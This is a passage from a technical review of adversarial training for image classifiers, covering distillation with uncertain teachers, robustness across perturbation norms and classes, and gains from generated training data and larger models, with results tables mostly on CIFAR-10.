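In adversarial distillation, a robust teacher network, usually larger than the student, predicts class probabilities for each image, and the student trains on attacked images to match these soft labels. This should keep the student from becoming overconfident on hard images, but some highly robust teachers make students worse.

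Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (a separate study from that of Lee and colleagues), looked for the cause in images that a given network cannot learn robustly. For each architecture they trained 60 networks, using ten random seeds for each of two kinds of adversarial training and four distillation teachers. They saved each network at its peak robust accuracy and listed the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the list included 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10.

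The list of hard images shrinks as networks get larger, which matters for the memorisation argument. If these images contained nothing robust to learn, a larger network would not learn them either. Some of them must therefore contain robust patterns that small networks cannot represent.

This explains how a strong teacher can do harm. With two classes, the training signal for an image is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose the student cannot represent the relevant pattern and gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the signal is zero and the image does not change the student. If the teacher gives 0.99, the signal is −0.49, and the student can reduce it only by fitting accidental details of that image, as it would with the ordinary label.

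Lee and Chung proved a version of this for a two-layer network. The student's robust error on new images tends to zero with an uncertain teacher, but a few unlearnable images are enough to keep it near 50% or above with a confident teacher or ordinary adversarial training. The proof requires the number of input dimensions to be roughly the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2.5 billion dimensions, while an image has 3,072 values. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but separate evidence is needed to show that it occurs in real networks.

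Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 subset with unlearnable ones and trained ResNet-18 students. Late overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images when the students were trained with standard adversarial training or learned from a confident teacher. When they learned from an uncertain teacher, test robustness stayed stable.

They also ran five distillation methods with each of two teachers. One teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images had an average entropy of 0.059, close to certainty. The other teacher's predictions had an average entropy of 1.882, out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. Averaged over the five methods, students of the confident teacher lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak and ended at 40.68% under AutoAttack. Students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.53 points and ended at 50.59%, with slightly higher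 clean accuracy.

The two teachers also differ in size and training data, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty. A larger set of public robust models provides stronger evidence. Across these models, a student's robust accuracy correlated positively with its teacher's entropy on hard images and negatively with its teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack. Checking the entropy takes little compute, because the images that one standard adversarially trained network misclassifies at its peak are a good enough substitute for the full list of hard images.

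### Forgetting what classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) argues that, besides memorising examples, models late in training rely less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps to separate a car from a frog, but it also raises the score for truck. When the label is 100% car, the loss penalises any probability given to truck. Once the training loss is low, the easiest way to lower it further is to rely less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

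To measure this, they computed how much each internal feature contributes to a class's score on attacked test images, then compared the lists of contributions between classes. Similar lists mean the network uses the same features for both classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and then dropped. With distillation, where the soft labels can give an image of a car some probability of being a truck, the best and last versions of the network differed little.

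These measurements show that the two declines happen together, but not that losing shared features causes the fall in robustness. Memorised details belong to individual pictures, so memorisation alone would also make the classes look less alike. Softer labels are the remedy under both accounts, but the memorisation account implies that a label should reflect how hard the image is, while the shared-feature account implies that it should reflect which classes resemble each other. Uniform label smoothing does neither, which fits its small gains in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

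### When hard images help

Losch and colleagues found that attacking hard images spreads robustness to other images better than attacking easy ones. That seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but the two experiments asked different questions:

| | Losch and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hard images | Attacked | Removed |
| Other images | Kept, without an attack | Kept and attacked |
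| Norm and budget | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
| Difficulty | Average entropy in an ordinary network | Number of wrong answers during training |
| Network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |

The first experiment attacks only some of the images but trains on all of them, so an easy image contributes even without an attack. Attacking hard images helps more than attacking easy ones. The second experiment attacks every image it keeps, so it tests only whether the hard ones should be included. A hard image can therefore be a better target than an easy one when only some images are attacked, and still do more harm than good when all the others are attacked too.

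The norm and budget also matter. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the late fall on CIFAR-10 was 8.2 points under $\ell_\infty$ and 2.7 under $\ell_2$, so fitting hard images probably does less damage in Losch and colleagues' $\ell_2$ setting. But the norm probably isn't the whole explanation, because Losch and colleagues describe their $\ell_\infty$ results as similar.

Early stopping also hides part of the harm from hard examples. Losch and colleagues kept only the most robust version of each network. In Lee and colleagues' runs, removing the hardest 10% gained 2.7 points at the end of training but only 0.8 at the best epoch, although the two runs removed the images at different times. Entropy and error counts can rank the same image very differently, as with a mislabelled photograph that the network classifies confidently.

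A decisive experiment would use a single ranking of the CIFAR-10 images by difficulty and compare three ways of treating one fifth of them during training: attacking them, keeping them clean or removing them. It would attack all the other images in every case. It would repeat the comparison for the hardest fifth, the easiest fifth and a random fifth, under both norms and with a small and a large network. AutoAttack would score both the last epoch and an epoch chosen on held-out images, over several runs.

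If hard images only cause memorisation, removing them should give the highest robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with the largest lead at the last epoch. If they contain rare robust patterns, training on attacked versions of them should close the gap as the network grows. Training on them unperturbed may give the worst results, since leaving misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robustness in the MART experiment.

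## Perturbation types and image classes left unprotected

A network can have high average robust accuracy and still misclassify almost every image under a different attack, or most images of one class. Standard adversarial training allows both failures because it trains on perturbations bounded in a single norm and sums the loss without regard to class.

### Robustness measured across norms

In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, each against attacks in one norm, then tested every network against all three norms, with budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, about 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and about 7.8 for $\ell_1$. The network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 44.9% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 55.0% under $\ell_2$ and 26.2% under $\ell_1$. On SVHN, accuracy under $\ell_1$ was 8.2%.

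Researchers summarise such results with union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. A network with 60% accuracy under each of three attacks can have a union accuracy from 0% to 60%, depending on how much the sets of misclassified images overlap. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent, with training time in hours. The sections below explain the methods in the lower five rows.

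| Training attack | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 86.8 | 44.9 | 55.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| $\ell_2$ only | 89.4 | 28.8 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 28.6 | 3.7 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Average of all three | 86.0 | 34.1 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 34.1 | 16.9 |
| Worst of the three | 84.2 | 39.9 | 64.5 | 57.9 | 39.7 | 16.3 |
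| Steepest descent across norms | 82.7 | 43.5 | 63.1 | 54.3 | 42.7 | 16.7 |
| One drawn at random per batch | 86.6 | 35.1 | 66.9 | 61.8 | 35.0 | 5.5 |
| Random draw with consistency loss and noise generator | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 41.4 | 8.4 |

The 80.7% in the $\ell_1$ row is doubtful. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, also trained a network on $\ell_1$ PGD examples. The network resisted that attack reasonably well, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added gradient-free attacks, a sign of gradient masking. They used a larger $\ell_1$ budget (12), so the two figures are not directly comparable.

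### Changes that no norm describes well

An attacker can also move pixels slightly, shift colours or add synthetic snow. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested an $\ell_\infty$-trained WideResNet-28-10 against twelve attacks, ten of them outside the $\ell_p$ norms. Its accuracy averaged 48.66%, close to its 50.98% under $\ell_\infty$. Its lowest accuracy under a single attack was 6.34%, against StAdv, which shifts pixel positions. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every attack, was 1.31%.

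*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a public leaderboard, is the largest comparison of this kind. It tests 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. A network's score on an attack is its accuracy divided by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, times 100. The best average score was 67.76. The best worst-case score was 3.30, which means that if the ResNet-18 reached 50% accuracy on that attack, the network would reach 1.65%. All 16 networks did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

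The worst-case score is harsh because it depends on a network's weakest result across 180 attacks, and the leading networks had trained on fewer than 12% of them. But each result is divided by a specialist's accuracy, so a low score can't be explained just by an attack being too strong. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to withstand. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic distortions, which stretch parts of the picture.

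### Why the types conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some kinds of robustness are mutually exclusive in the fragile-features model of Tsipras and colleagues. With 10,000 weak features, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse all the weak features but cannot change the sign of the strong one. Reversing the weak features takes an $\ell_1$ budget of 600, so an $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 hardly moves their average, but it can reverse the strong feature from +1 to −1.

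An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features lean negative could be a positive example after the $\ell_\infty$ attack or a negative one after the $\ell_1$ attack. A classifier cannot tell these cases apart, so either answer is wrong in one of them. No classifier can therefore average better than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, the same as guessing.

Robustness to one perturbation type conflicts less with robustness to another on photographs. With budgets of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and about 7.8 for $\ell_1$, separate CIFAR-10 networks reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy on the attacks they were trained against. A single network trained on both reached a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% that would be possible without conflict. Both of Tramèr and Boneh's joint training methods reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so some of the shortfall is a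 failure to generalise.

Union accuracy lets the attacker choose only one type of change per image, so it misses attacks that combine types. Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker $\ell_\infty$ change with a smaller rotation and shift. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both types dropped from 65.7% union accuracy to 56.0% under the combination. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, which fits their proof that such mixtures give the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

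### Training on every type at once

The simplest remedy is to run every attack on every image. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to use the results. With $n$ attacks and $L_k$ as the loss on the example from attack $k$, the loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}L_k \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\max_k L_k$$

Training on the average loss uses all the adversarial examples, while training on the maximum loss uses only the most harmful one and so matches union accuracy more closely. By the usual count, averaging three ten-step attacks takes 69 forward passes per batch instead of 23.

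Maini and colleagues objected that both versions run each attack in isolation. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds one perturbation and reconsiders the norm at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. Take one step in the best direction for each norm, and project each result into that norm's budget.
3. Keep whichever of the three candidates has the highest loss, and continue from there.

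The best step direction depends on the norm. On the two-pixel classifier with weights (3, −2), an $\ell_\infty$ step changes both pixels by the same amount, an $\ell_2$ step changes them in the ratio 3 to 2, and an $\ell_1$ step changes only the first. For images, practical $\ell_1$ steps change many values at once, because changing one of 3,072 values at a time is too slow.

On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, multi steepest descent reached 47.0% union accuracy, against 40.6% for the average, 34.9% for the maximum and 15.6% for $\ell_\infty$ training alone. The test covered 1,000 images and predates AutoAttack. Madaan and colleagues later measured a smaller lead and found the maximum ahead of the average. Maini and colleagues had seen the same order on MNIST, where they found that the maximum needed careful tuning, partly because of gradient masking. Multi steepest descent led both in each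 study.

### One random type per batch

Madaan and colleagues reduced the computation by drawing one attack type uniformly at random for each batch, so training needs only one attack per image however many types there are. On CIFAR-10, this took 5.5 hours and reached 35.0% union accuracy, compared with 16.9 hours and 34.1% for averaging all three attacks.

The two results are close because the expected loss of a uniform draw is the average loss over the types, so both methods minimize the same objective. Its weakness is that a point gained on an easy type counts as much as a point gained on a hard one. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training alone, the random draw gained 35.6 points under $\ell_1$ and 11.9 under $\ell_2$, and lost 9.8 under $\ell_\infty$. The average rose by nearly 13 points, but $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, at 35.1%, was now almost the only limit on union accuracy.

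Splitting the batches equally among the perturbation types therefore leaves the model undertrained on the hardest one, because two of every three batches contain no $\ell_\infty$ examples. The theorem above suggests that the $\ell_1$ batches may even encourage the model to use features that an $\ell_\infty$ attack can reverse.

Madaan and colleagues fixed much of this without changing the draw. They added a consistency loss that trains the network to give similar predictions for the clean image, its attacked version and a noisy copy. This raised union accuracy to 40.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 80.3%. Adding a second network that learns what noise to add raised union accuracy to 41.4% and clean accuracy to 81.7%, so most of the gain in robustness came from the consistency loss.

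### Letting the errors set the shares

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, instead start from a network that is already robust under one norm and train it a little longer on the two extreme norms, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_2$ norm lies between them, and a network that is close to linear around an image and resists both extremes also resists blends of the two. Each batch uses one attack, drawn with probability

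$$P(k)=\frac{\text{err}_k}{\sum_j \text{err}_j}$$

where $\text{err}_k$ is a running average of the network's error under attack $k$. Applied to the three error rates of Madaan and colleagues' randomly trained network, this rule would give $\ell_\infty$ about 48% of the batches, $\ell_1$ 28% and $\ell_2$ 24%.

Starting from a robust network, the method needed only three epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. It used as little as a third of the computation of other multi-norm training methods, and its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 passed 51%. Part of that result comes from the starting network, which has to be trained first.

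*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of dividing plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. It uses 21 attacks, three based on norms and 18 others such as fog, blur and JPEG artefacts. An attack's payout combines how fast its own loss has been falling with a share of any change in the losses of the other attacks since each was last used. A bonus for rarely used attacks ensures that every attack continues to be used.

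When Wang and colleagues trained an $\ell_\infty$-robust network on one attack after another, for three epochs each, the losses in robustness outweighed the gains. Training on norm-bounded attacks usually improved robustness to other kinds of perturbation, but training on most of those other kinds reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

The bandit's measured benefit is small. On CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 51.79% with the bandit, 51.41% with fixed probabilities and 51.50% with Croce and Hein's rule, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points across five runs. Accuracy averaged over the three norms was 0.9 points lower with the bandit than with fixed probabilities. The bandit has a clearer advantage over running all 21 attacks each time, which took 47,241 seconds instead of 2,408 and was no more accurate on average.

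Those averages cannot show whether the network improved against the hardest attack, and the bandit's reward gives some reason to doubt that it did. Croce and Hein's rule picks an attack more often when the network does badly against it. The bandit picks an attack more often when training on it is making progress, so a hard attack on which the network is stuck earns a low reward and depends on the bonus to be picked.

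### Adding attacks after deployment

Training on even a well-balanced mixture of attacks covers only known attacks. Continual robust training, proposed by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, starts with one attack and briefly fine-tunes the network whenever a new one appears. Naive fine-tuning reduces protection against earlier attacks. Ten epochs on StAdv lowered an $\ell_2$-trained network's accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks from 69.7% to 45.45%. Ten more epochs on $\ell_\infty$ lowered its accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.17%.

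They proved that the difference in loss between two attacks is at most proportional to how far the attacks can move the network's logits, plus a term for the limited sample. This suggests a penalty on the largest such movement:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'}\lVert f(x')-f(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $f$ gives the logits, $m$ is the number of images and $x'$ ranges over the permitted changes to $x_i$. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES but measures distance between logits instead of probabilities. With the penalty, the same fine-tuning on StAdv lowered $\ell_2$ accuracy by 7.6 points instead of 24.3.

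The next table compares CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, after training on four attacks together ($\ell_2$, StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ and a colour-shifting attack called ReColor) and after adding them one by one.

| Training | Clean | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, worst case | 84.30 | 54.18 | 37.44 | 61.09 |
| All four, averaged | 87.77 | 54.50 | 30.39 | 51.55 |
| All four, one at random per batch | 86.32 | 54.27 | 30.76 | 13.15 |
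| One by one, with the penalty | 87.62 | 58.85 | 34.92 | 26.86 |

The first three methods have almost the same average accuracy, but their union accuracies differ by seven points. One-by-one training takes less than half the time of the worst-case method and comes within 2.5 points of its union accuracy. But on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on all the attacks from the start did better than one-by-one training.

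The penalty also helped against attacks the network was not trained on. With training on $\ell_2$ attacks only, union accuracy on the four attacks was 1.24% without the penalty and 31.27% with it, although the StAdv test used only 20 steps. The best of the penalties that Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tried reached 8.36% union accuracy against the wider set of twelve attacks, which is below random guessing.

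Work in 2026 has brought small gains in union accuracy for the three norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to one or more expert networks derived from a curve through weight space. It reached 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.21% for multi steepest descent, and 39.65% against 35.84% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. *S2O* (2026), a regulariser based on weight statistics, reports the best union accuracy so far for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, which allow 2/255 and 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and share an $\ell_1$ budget of 12. Which norm is hardest depends on the budgets, so union accuracies from different studies are rarely comparable.

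### Unequal robustness across classes

Adversarial training also protects some classes much better than others. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 93% of clean CIFAR-10 cars and 65% of clean cats. Under an 8/255 attack, those figures fell to 67% and 17%, widening the gap from 28 points to 50. Ordinary training does not produce such large gaps, and class size is not the cause because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the fully trained network of Losch and colleagues also had higher robust accuracy on cars (85%) than on cats (41%).

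A model with a single score per image shows how an attack can widen the accuracy gap between classes. Suppose the scores of an easy class have mean −3 and standard deviation 1, those of a hard class have mean +3 and standard deviation 2, and the classifier separates the two with a threshold. The threshold with the fewest errors is about −0.78, which gives 98.7% accuracy on the easy class and 97.0% on the hard one.

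If an attacker can move every score by 1 towards the other class, the best threshold becomes −0.34. Robust accuracy is then 95.2% on the easy class and 87.9% on the hard one. The gap also widens on clean images, with 99.6% accuracy on the easy class and 95.3% on the hard one, because the threshold has moved towards the hard class.

### Weights, budgets and margins for each class

Giving errors on the hard class double weight during training moves the threshold to −0.67 and gives both classes 90.9% robust accuracy. The hard class gains 3.0 points, the easy one loses 4.3, and the average falls from 91.5% to 90.9%. Training against a shift of 2.4 on the hard class, and still 1 on the easy one, leads to the same threshold. In this model, class weights and class budgets are therefore two ways to make the same trade-off between the classes' accuracies.

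Fair robust learning, the method of Xu and colleagues, adjusts both class weights and the perturbation budgets used in training. It splits each class's robust error into natural error and boundary error, as TRADES does, and limits how far either may exceed the average over all classes. When a class exceeds the limit for natural error, the method increases its weight. Extra weight worked less well for boundary error, so when a class exceeds that limit, the method enlarges its perturbation budget, which should widen its margin.

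Later methods disagree about whether hard classes should get a larger or smaller attack budget. Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives a smaller budget to classes whose training images the network defends less often. Its rationale is that training on attacks the network cannot resist does little for a hard class. Some per-image methods weaken the attack near the decision boundary for the same reason. Distance-aware fair adversarial training (2024) instead gives hard classes more weight and margin, taken mainly from the similar classes whose decision regions border theirs.

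Losch and colleagues also attacked only one class during training, which is more extreme than any weighting scheme. The attacked class always became more robust than under full training. Robustness rose from 53% to 80% for birds and from 60% to 84% for deer, but only from 41% to 50% for cats. When only cats were attacked, the other nine classes kept only about half of the 72% robustness they averaged under full training.

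Cats remained far less robust than cars even when the attack was reserved for cats, which suggests that competition between classes explains only part of the problem. Weights and budgets can move the boundary between cats and dogs, but they cannot give the network robust features it has not found. Wei, Guo and Wang's findings on shared features support using labels that reflect which classes resemble each other. Such labels need not make one class less robust to make another more so.

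Worst-class accuracy needs more careful interpretation than average accuracy. A CIFAR-10 class has only 1,000 test images, so an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and picking the lowest of ten classes adds a downward bias. Measured accuracy also depends on the attack, and Sow and colleagues used only PGD to measure their gains on the most vulnerable classes.

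## More training data and larger models

The largest gains in robust accuracy have come from training larger networks on more images while treating every image the same way, rather than from changing weights, budgets, curricula or mixtures of attacks. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust classification needs far more examples than ordinary classification, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

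### From found images to generated ones

The first extra images were real, unlabelled photographs from outside the dataset, which Carmon and colleagues and three other groups independently proposed training on in 2019. For CIFAR-10, these came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the outside pictures with artificial ones:

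1. Train an ordinary classifier and an image generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Draw new images from the generator and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images.

Generated images help because they differ from the originals, which makes it harder for a network to succeed by fitting incidental details of particular images. They add no information about the classes beyond what the originals contain, because the generator was trained only on the originals. Even very crude images help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew a million blurry images from these distributions. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when these images made up a fifth of the training mixture.

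Better image generators help more. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares several on WideResNet-28-10. Images from two older types of generator added 1.55 and 1.07 points, while those from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, added 6.29. Training on a million generated images alone gave better results than training on the 50,000 originals alone.

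*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept nearly the same training procedure but switched to a newer diffusion model. The table shows the effect of extra images on one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is the lowest that RobustBench lists for each network.

| Extra images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
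|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Real photographs | 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 1 million, older diffusion model | 2021 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 100 million, older diffusion model | 2021 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 50 million, newer diffusion model | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Clean accuracy rose by 8.0 points from the first row to the last, and robust accuracy rose by 13.6. The additional images do not explain all of this gain, because the networks with more images also trained for more epochs, from 400 with 1 million images to 2,000 with 50 million. An epoch in the 2023 experiments always has 50,000 images, 20% or 30% of them originals, whatever the size of the collection.

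Extra images also increase the benefit of using a larger network. With 1 million generated images, WideResNet-70-16 was 2.2 points more robust than the much smaller WideResNet-28-10, and with 50 million the gap grew to 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues also report that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness late in training.

The benefit of generated images depends on the data used to train the generator. On Tiny-ImageNet, a million images from a generator trained on that dataset alone raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet, robust accuracy reached 31.30%. Most of the larger gain therefore depends on photographs from outside Tiny-ImageNet, which affect the classifier through the generator.

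### A scaling law for robustness

To measure how far this approach can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing each image to the network about once. They repeated this with image sets of different quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID is a statistical distance between generated and real images, and it is zero for a perfect match.

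They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of training data grows. $E$ is the loss that remains when network size and data are both unlimited. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, and $E$ falls from 0.56 at an FID of 1.76 to 0.48 for perfect images. The fitted formula predicted the loss on two image sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

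Training a WideResNet with $N$ weights on $D$ images takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, because the network uses each weight at many positions in an image and each image needs 27 forward passes. As the number of operations grows, the lowest loss comes from increasing $N$ and $D$ at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about 3 times as large and train on about 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, a larger share of the computation should go to enlarging the network, because additional poor images help less.

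By this rule, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

The largest run trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 300 million distinct generated images, repeating some to reach 500 million samples in total. It took more than $10^{21}$ operations and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. By the formula, it used roughly seven times the computation of the 79-million-weight network, and its robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

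### The predicted plateau

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful graphics processors of 2024. They conclude that progress needs better training algorithms and architectures as well as scale.

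The plateau is much less certain than the measurements behind it. The largest run in the fit took about $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations, so the estimate of $10^{30}$ extrapolates by a factor of four billion. The result also depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler one, a power law with no minimum loss. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, which is below the 0.56 that the main formula treats as the minimum. The experiments support slow improvement over the range they cover, but they cannot show where it stops.

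### Attacked images that people get wrong

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's general-purpose AI model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each answer. The three people then classified the clean versions.

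An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four answers were right, or if one person was right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The others showed no clear object.

If people classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

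The often-quoted figure of about 10% for images spoiled by attacks is somewhat too high. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set. People also made mistakes on the clean versions, though their accuracy there was on average 25 points higher, a difference of about 660 images, or 6.6% of the test set. The rest of their errors come from pictures that are hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels even without an attack.

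The study is also small, and its three human participants were on the team that trained the network. The match between 90.46% and the plateau may be partly a coincidence, since the images came from an attack on one particular network. But the study establishes that a budget of 8/255 can change what some photographs show, whereas the CIFAR-10 label changes that Tramèr and colleagues cited needed 25/255. The difference probably comes from the network under attack, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

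### The best results so far

The highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison is 75.28%, for a WideResNet-94-16 that Amini and colleagues modified after training. Their modification removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages, which blocks some of the gradients that AutoAttack relies on. According to RobustBench, an attack that works around this lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%. The unmodified network has 73.71% and ranks first on RobustBench.

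The same modification failed in the same way on two other networks. One modified network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the original's 71.07%. The other, on CIFAR-100, fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original's 42.66%. That original, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, leads RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure without such a modification, using a different architecture. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. The largest network reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. RobustBench, whose newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, does not list this network.

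Transformers depend heavily on generated images. A smaller one, trained for 1,000 epochs, reached 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD with only the original images and 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. With only generated images it reached 73.56%, so the originals were almost unnecessary.

Longer training also raised accuracy under AutoAttack. The smaller transformer scored 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000, and the larger one scored 72.17% after 2,000 and 74.97% after 10,000. If an epoch has 50,000 images, as in the procedure Wu and colleagues followed, 10,000 epochs are 500 million samples, as many as in the largest WideResNet run.

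More data helps less without adversarial training, at least against other kinds of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against attacks such as geometric masks, image corruption and shifts in artistic style. Ten times more data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attacks' success rate, and ten times more weights with a 13.4-point drop. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so these two effects overlap. None of the attacks limited the size of the change, so the results are weak evidence about robustness at 8/255.

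### Whether changes to the procedure still help

On a fixed dataset, a good new loss, budget rule or schedule typically adds one to three points under AutoAttack. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), for example, a new loss with no extra images raised WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.12 points over TRADES, and its clean accuracy by 2.54 points. Generated images and longer training raised the same network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 30.03% to 42.67%, and its clean accuracy from 60.86% to 75.22%.

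Combining the two kinds of improvement could still help more than either alone. RobustBench has a few pairs of networks that share an architecture and use similar data, but one network in each pair has a modified loss or training step. The table gives their accuracy in percent without and with the change, using the closest available match as the baseline.

| Change | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
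|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | None | 84.92 → 85.36 | 53.08 → 56.17 |
| Weight perturbation | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Real photographs | 89.69 → 88.25 | 59.53 → 60.04 |
| Helper examples | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 million generated | 83.53 → 86.86 | 56.66 → 57.09 |
| Helper examples | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1 million generated | 87.33 → 88.16 | 60.75 → 60.97 |
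| IKL loss | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 20 million generated | 92.44 → 92.16 | 67.31 → 67.73 |
| IKL loss | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 50 million generated | 72.58 → 73.85 | 38.83 → 39.18 |

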